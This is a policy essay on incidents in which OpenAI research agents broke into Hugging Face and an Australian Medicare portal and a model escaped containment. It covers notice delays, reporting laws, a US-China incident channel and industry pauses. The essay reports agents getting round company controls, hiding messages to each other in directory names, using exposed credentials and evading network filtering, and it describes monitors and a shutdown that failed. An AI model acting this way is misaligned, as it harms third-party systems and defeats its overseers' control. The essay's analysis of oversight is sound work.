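Hugging Face was notified soonest, but it had already found the intruder and announced the intrusion publicly before OpenAI knew about it. Without that announcement, OpenAI would have had more trouble working out what the credentials it found on 20 July meant. Services Australia, which had detected nothing, waited nine times as long as Hugging Face to be notified.

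In every row where both intervals are known, the experimenter spent longer unaware of the problem than deciding whether and how to report it. The Australian agencies may be an exception if the true figures lie at the edges of their ranges. A strict deadline for notice would have shortened only the time spent deciding. A deadline that runs from discovery may even discourage a company from looking hard for problems, unless it also has a duty to monitor its tests.

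JFrog fared much better than the Australian agencies. OpenAI discovered the takeover of JFrog's software on 5 July and reported the flaw the next day. OpenAI depended on the software and needed it repaired, but the quick report also followed a routine that security teams have practised for decades. There was no equivalent routine for telling a foreign government that a model had got into its website while looking up medicine prices.

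### Whom OpenAI decided to notify

In September OpenAI explained which outsiders it would notify about the activity its review was uncovering. The trade publication MeriTalk reports three grounds, set out on 25 September:

- a model may have bypassed security controls
- a model may have made an online service less available
- a model's unapproved behaviour harmed someone else's website or service in another way

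OpenAI sends a notice even when it cannot tell whether data were meant to be public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). The company says a notice does not mean that a model saw private information or compromised a system.

OpenAI sorted its findings into five categories. Models had bypassed access controls, used credentials left exposed, sent commands to a site through its public forms, and reached the inner workings of a service. The fifth category is "agent spam", in which models post material on other people's sites that somebody may have to clean up.

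By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Some ran government, university or public agency websites, which models visit because testers direct them to authoritative sources. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were among those affected. OpenAI confirmed that its models had visited the SEC and Census Bureau sites but said the information they accessed was public.

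These criteria are broader than those in the nuclear notification treaty or the International Law Commission's articles, because they cover even a copied file or a defaced page. The rule for doubtful cases also removes a common excuse for silence, that the experimenter judged the incident too small to mention.

The criteria still leave every judgement to OpenAI. It decides what counts as a bypass, and it sends notices as its review proceeds. It usually withholds the names of affected organisations, although they are free to identify themselves. Withholding a name is reasonable while the site still has an open flaw, because publishing it would tell attackers where to look. But without the names, outsiders cannot compare the list of incidents with the list of notices, so they have to take the company's word that it has told everyone who met its criteria.

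A low threshold can also produce notices that nobody reads, because an organisation warned about every stray visit by a model will soon give each warning less attention. The Medicare email shows how easily a serious warning can sit in a queue. OpenAI could reduce this problem by stating at the top of each notice whether the recipient has a flaw to fix.

### The reasons for delay and the replies

OpenAI said it delayed notifying the Australian agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In July, Hugging Face had given a useful warning while it was still investigating. Under the nuclear notification treaty written after Chernobyl, a state likewise need only provide the information it has at the time, followed by updates. OpenAI could have sent the Medicare email in August, reporting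 just that a model had got into the portal and that the portal had a flaw.

Altman gave a different reason for the slow pace of the wider review. He said OpenAI had to find the incidents in a vast quantity of records and then work with each organisation, and it was dealing with the most severe cases first. Infobae reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of logs with nearly 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems filtered the results three times before researchers looked at them. The volume of records explains why OpenAI took until August to find the Medicare case, but not the four-week delay after it had found it.

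Security is a third reason. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models behaving in ways that nobody intended. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", which appears to allow more time before the company reports them publicly, though it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The first six reports did not include the Australian case. Delaying publication until the owner has fixed a flaw is standard and sensible, but it is also an argument for warning the owner privately straight away, since the owner can't start the repair without knowing about the flaw.

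OpenAI also treated some incidents as research findings. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found two months of apparent agent activity on a public wiki. They had no access to OpenAI's systems and relied on clues such as account names that hinted at the company, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had regarded the wiki activity as another example of behaviour already described in its research, SiliconANGLE reports. By contrast, OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in through its security procedures, and the break-in became public a day after the company recognised it. OpenAI said the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security incident.

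That is true, and it probably also explains why the team that saw the warning signs in May did not prompt a larger response. But the distinction makes little difference to the people affected. The volunteers who run a wiki have to clean up the same pages whether the experimenter classifies the episode as a security matter or a research matter.

After the Hugging Face announcement, security researchers and executives wanted more than notice and pressed OpenAI for details of what its models had done. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete. The next day Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100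 million of computing power for building defences. The technical report appeared 36 days after the first announcement. That seems a reasonable time for a full reconstruction, given that OpenAI had already told Hugging Face, published its preliminary findings and reported the flaws to the software's maker.

Anthropic, by contrast, published within nine days of starting to look, and its experience is the best evidence that the drawbacks of publishing quickly are acceptable. Its quick search missed a fourth incident, and it then corrected the count. The organisations in the first three incidents lost nothing by this, and the organisation in the fourth would probably not have heard any sooner if Anthropic had waited to finish the search before publishing.

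The companies deserve some credit. In the cost model, a company can be better off staying silent when victims are unlikely to trace the culprit. The Australian government had not noticed the break-in for almost three months, so OpenAI could probably have said nothing and escaped blame. It reported the break-in anyway and faced an investigation into whether it had committed a crime. If honest notices bring only punishment, other companies may check their own logs less carefully. But Albanese complained that the notice was late, and a government can penalise late notices more heavily than prompt ones without discouraging notice altogether.

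### What an earlier warning could have changed

OpenAI could have told Hugging Face the dates of the hacking tests in advance. It knew when it was going to run them, and by July its own logs showed that agents had visited Hugging Face in search of files. Hugging Face might then have searched for exposed access tokens and cancelled them, including the 14 that an agent found in a public dataset on 10 July. That would have made the break-in harder but might not have prevented it, because the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software that neither company knew about.

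OpenAI could not realistically have warned the Medicare portal's operators in advance. The task was to look up spending on medicines, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to consider dangerous, and the model could have tried any of thousands of websites. If a developer warned all of them before each research task, their operators would ignore the warnings.

Restraint would have helped Hugging Face far more. If the on-call team had stopped the test on 27 June, or if OpenAI had kept its tests closed after 5 July until it understood how the agents had reached the internet, the agents would not have been running on 11 July. Either step would have delayed an internal evaluation by some days or weeks. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also found that its new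 monitoring, had it been running on those tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A standing contact between the companies would have helped only after the break-in. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, but only as supplier and customer. If their security teams had compared evidence that day, they might have used the OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's investigation to identify the source of the intrusion up to three days earlier. The intrusion was already over by then, but Hugging Face could have stopped looking for an unknown criminal and learned sooner which credentials the agents had stored elsewhere.

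Hugging Face could have used such a contact even without knowing who was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to an open model on their own machines. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence only after discovering its own role in the attack. An emergency line at each frontier developer that could grant such access within hours would also help victims of ordinary criminals.

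In Australia, faster incident notice would have saved more time than a better point of contact. Of the 83 days, at least 29 passed after OpenAI recorded the breach. The mailbox added about a day and a half, and Services Australia took another 11 days to ask OpenAI for details. Throughout that time, somebody with worse intentions could have found the portal's flaw, though no evidence has emerged that anyone did. OpenAI's model had read aggregate statistics, file names and parts of the server's program files and settings, but the company found no sign that the model had reached patient records or credentials. The delay therefore probably did little harm. With a portal that held patient records, the same 29-day delay could have been very harmful.

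None of these measures would have worked for the software maintainer. Telling the maintainer beforehand that a model might use fake identities would have spoiled the test, and telling them afterwards would not have given back the time they had lost. The UK AI Security Institute could have asked the project's leaders for permission without alerting the maintainer, as the Minnesota researchers could have done with senior Linux developers. Or it could have used a maintainer who had agreed to play the part.

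## Reporting duties, a US-China channel and voluntary pauses, July to December 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required AI companies to report some incidents. New York had passed a similar law that was not yet in force, and the European Commission could not enforce the European Union's rules for another three weeks. All three have companies report to governments, and none offers much to a victim like Hugging Face.

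### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
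- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

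The company must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the last category could apply. OpenAI's agents got round the company's controls and passed messages to each other by hiding them in directory names. Their test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests of deception may not apply. But OpenAI itself judges whether the agents' behaviour was deception and whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't check its judgement by asking the state for a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The Medicare breach almost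 certainly fell outside the law, since the agent hurt nobody and got round a website's restrictions rather than OpenAI's.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists the same four kinds of incident. The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. IRMI, an insurance publisher, explains that the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The second trigger is useful because a company cannot postpone its report on the grounds that its investigation is still open, which was OpenAI's reason for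 the delay in Australia.

The penalties are low. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly preparing for stock market listings at trillion-dollar valuations (Fortune, 2026), and a $1 million fine is a millionth of $1 trillion. Bad publicity from concealing an incident would probably worry them more than the fine.

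The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the company learns its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day rule fits the Hugging Face break-in better than any rule in the American laws. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and an internal research model did most of the hacking.

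| | Incidents | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to warn the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | None |
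| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | None |

An official who receives a report could pass the warning on. California may send reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies, and to the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. New York may share them with other government bodies. Neither state's sharing provision mentions private companies whose systems a model has entered. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The 24-hour rule comes closest to a warning for victims, because the police can alert people in danger, but it covers only threats to life and health.

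Ordinary data breach laws do not fill this gap, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to tell its customers after a break-in. It can do so only if it has noticed the break-in, and Services Australia had not.

A deadline alone would have changed little in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the breach had counted under all three sets of rules, and all had been in force, the deadlines would have been 15 August in New York, 17 August under the European code and 27 August in California. OpenAI would have reported two to four weeks earlier than it did, but to officials in New York, Brussels and Sacramento. Services Australia would still have depended on one of those officials to inform it.

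SB 53 lets companies make their own commitments legally binding. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it responds to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI added its September criteria for notifying outsiders to its framework, it could probably be penalized for breaking them. OpenAI would lose little by adding them if it already intends to follow them.

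### Australia's decision

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, according to Reuters. They acknowledged that notice was at their own discretion. Welcoming such a law is easy when a government is already likely to impose one, but the companies also have a selfish reason to want it. Under a voluntary system, a company that reports a breach takes the blame for it, and a duty that applies to everyone removes much of the advantage competitors gain by staying silent.

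In November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of the review that followed the Medicare breach, including compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". The government will also consider changing the criminal law to deal with serious misconduct. A new regulator will oversee security during AI development and use, run independent evaluations and have the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

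Australia's plan is broader than the American laws because companies would have to report incidents even if nobody was hurt. It would cover the Medicare breach, and perhaps agents that leave unwanted material on a public wiki. The announcement did not specify the reporting deadline or who would receive the reports. When a model breaks into a government website, telling the regulator at least brings the warning closer to the victim, but an Australian company in Hugging Face's position would still need the regulator to pass the warning on.

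A reporting duty also does nothing until the company finds the breach, which may have taken OpenAI almost eight weeks in the Medicare case. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wanted testers to examine how agents do a task as well as whether they finish it (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). Such tests could catch an agent that does an innocent job in a forbidden way, as the Medicare agent did. Johnson also said Australia had no federal oversight of AI models at the time.

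### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin a government dialogue on AI. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, a much more contentious subject. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up an "incident line" and then discuss protocols. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted them to agree first on the leading dangers, and that his examples were uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government.

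Late on 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to CBS News, China's foreign ministry described a communication mechanism for incidents related to artificial intelligence. The difference may be only branding, since the White House said both leaders had chosen the new term. But an official who took "super intelligence" literally might not report a fault in an ordinary military drone, which the Chinese wording would cover.

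Bessent gave a fuller account in prepared remarks on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the Americans expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that either government would use the channel to swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not list the topics Bessent described.

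Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Neither government is known to have published rules for the channel. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

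The table compares what the two governments have made public with the US-Soviet arrangements for nuclear accidents and missile launches.

| | US-Soviet nuclear notices | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war; any long-range missile launch | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
| Content | For launches, the date, launch area and impact area | Unspecified |
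| Deadline | Immediately for accidents; 24 hours before launches | "Swiftly" |
| Operator | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers from 1988, staffed round the clock | Unspecified |

A channel could work despite some of these gaps. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement also didn't specify what a notice must contain, and the two countries didn't open dedicated centres until 17 years later. But it did define which events required a message. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

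Staffing may be just as important. According to Brookings, the Americans sent mainly technical experts to the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That channel did not survive the change of American administration, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how it was staffed. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, by contrast, have permanent staff and kept working through the collapse of the Soviet Union.

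A fast channel between the US and Chinese governments needs equally fast reporting from each country's developers to their own government. Suppose a model under test in California escapes and gets into the control system of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers trace the intruder to American servers, and their government has to decide whether the United States is attacking. The US government can send a useful message only if the developer has told it what happened. If the incident must be reported at all and nobody's life is in danger, the developer has up to 15 days to inform a state emergency office, which may choose whether to inform the federal government. The Chinese government may have responded by then.

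The recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government caught hacking a power company could claim that a model had escaped during a test. An American officer can check a Russian launch notice against the missile's path, but a Chinese official would need evidence from inside the American company, such as its test logs. Ending the intrusion quickly and listing the stolen credentials would make the explanation more believable but wouldn't prove it.

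Trump has ruled out going much further, saying in September, "I'm not looking to open it up." CBS News reports that he thought the United States was at least a year ahead and said it would not be "putting on brakes". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

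Supporters of the channel mostly ask for something narrower than Trump and Kratsios fear. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework unrealistic but recommends communication about incidents, warning that either country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, but thinks distrust could hinder even that.

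The supporters have the better argument on basic notices. A company can report that a model has escaped and where it has gone without revealing how it built the model or slowing anyone down. The superpowers exchanged launch notices for decades while they competed over missiles. Competition becomes an obstacle when the victim asks for help, because a description of what the model can do and which flaws it exploited is also useful to a competitor. The channel also provides nothing to third countries, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through it.

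### Halts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused some of its work before the new reporting duties took effect. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each kind of work before that work resumed, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

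On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI slowed the model's release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

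On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Before starting it, OpenAI wanted to train and test smaller models, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

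These conditions are sensible, but they are vague because OpenAI set no public standard for how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. By early September OpenAI had published a safety document describing Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot tell how long the pause delayed Astra because the original release date was unclear.

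Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026 because a company that stopped alone would let less careful developers move ahead. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune reported that by 2 September the company had paused some training anyway. Because Anthropic had dropped its promise, outsiders could not predict when it would pause.

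### The 30-minute rule and the September escape

OpenAI specifies when to stop dangerous activity more precisely than when to restart it. Software monitors the models and passes suspicious behaviour to more powerful automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity. The monitoring covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by Astra.

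This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when the on-call team saw unusual activity and decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

An escape tested the new system a month later, on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert was the most severe kind, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

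Still, this was a large improvement on July, when OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September the monitoring worked, but the mechanism for stopping the run failed. A company can test that mechanism beforehand by setting off a false alert, much as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers check their line every two hours.

OpenAI responded by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed its fixes and done more adversarial testing. It will not resume training the model that escaped and plans a new run with better alignment. This halt was more useful to outsiders than August's two-week pause in training because it also covered evaluations, and an evaluation had led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

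### Calls to slow the whole industry

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed a letter from that month as a landmark that partly united the frontier companies with people who want a much longer pause. It credited the advocacy groups Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and mentioned a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter.

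In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one, which is meant to interrupt the process in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If a company produced such a model once a year and could do nothing useful during the wait, the cycle would be 16 to 25% longer.

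Amodei's wait would give testers time to find dangerous abilities, but it would not by itself protect the people a test might endanger. Companies would presumably spend much of the 60 to 90 days testing the new model, and a model can escape during a test, so they would need secure test environments and a working stop rule from the first day.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* argued that the bill's definitions would criminalise existing AI. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

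David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The worry is that leading companies will help write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that asks for regulation of its own industry. But lawmakers can limit the problem by exempting smaller companies, as California and New York do by reserving their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The objection is also weak against a duty to warn victims, which a small company could fulfil with a phone call.

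The fear of losing ground to rivals is harder to answer. Bessent told CNBC that the labs "can slow down anytime they want to". That is true of each company separately, but Anthropic gave up its pause promise because others might carry on. Between countries, the effect of a pause depends on the size of the lead. If the United States is a year ahead, as Trump believes, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that lead. If the lead is only three months, the wait could use up nearly all of it. OpenAI's two-week pause used up far less in either case, so this objection applies mainly to long or repeated halts.

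The hardest part of a voluntary pause may be verifying it. Customers can see that a product is late, but not whether the company has stopped training a model in its own data centres. For OpenAI's halts, the public had to rely largely on the company's word. Outsiders can learn more when a company lets them in, as METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research did when they investigated, after the event, how the models behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposes, could check a pause while it was happening, provided they could see all the training runs and were free to report a breach.

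AI training has no equivalent of the seismic stations that let countries detect each other's nuclear tests, which is why the employees' letter asked for new tools. Until such tools exist, an American ban could stop American companies without much assurance that Chinese companies had stopped too. The announced agenda of the two governments' AI dialogue does not include limits on training.
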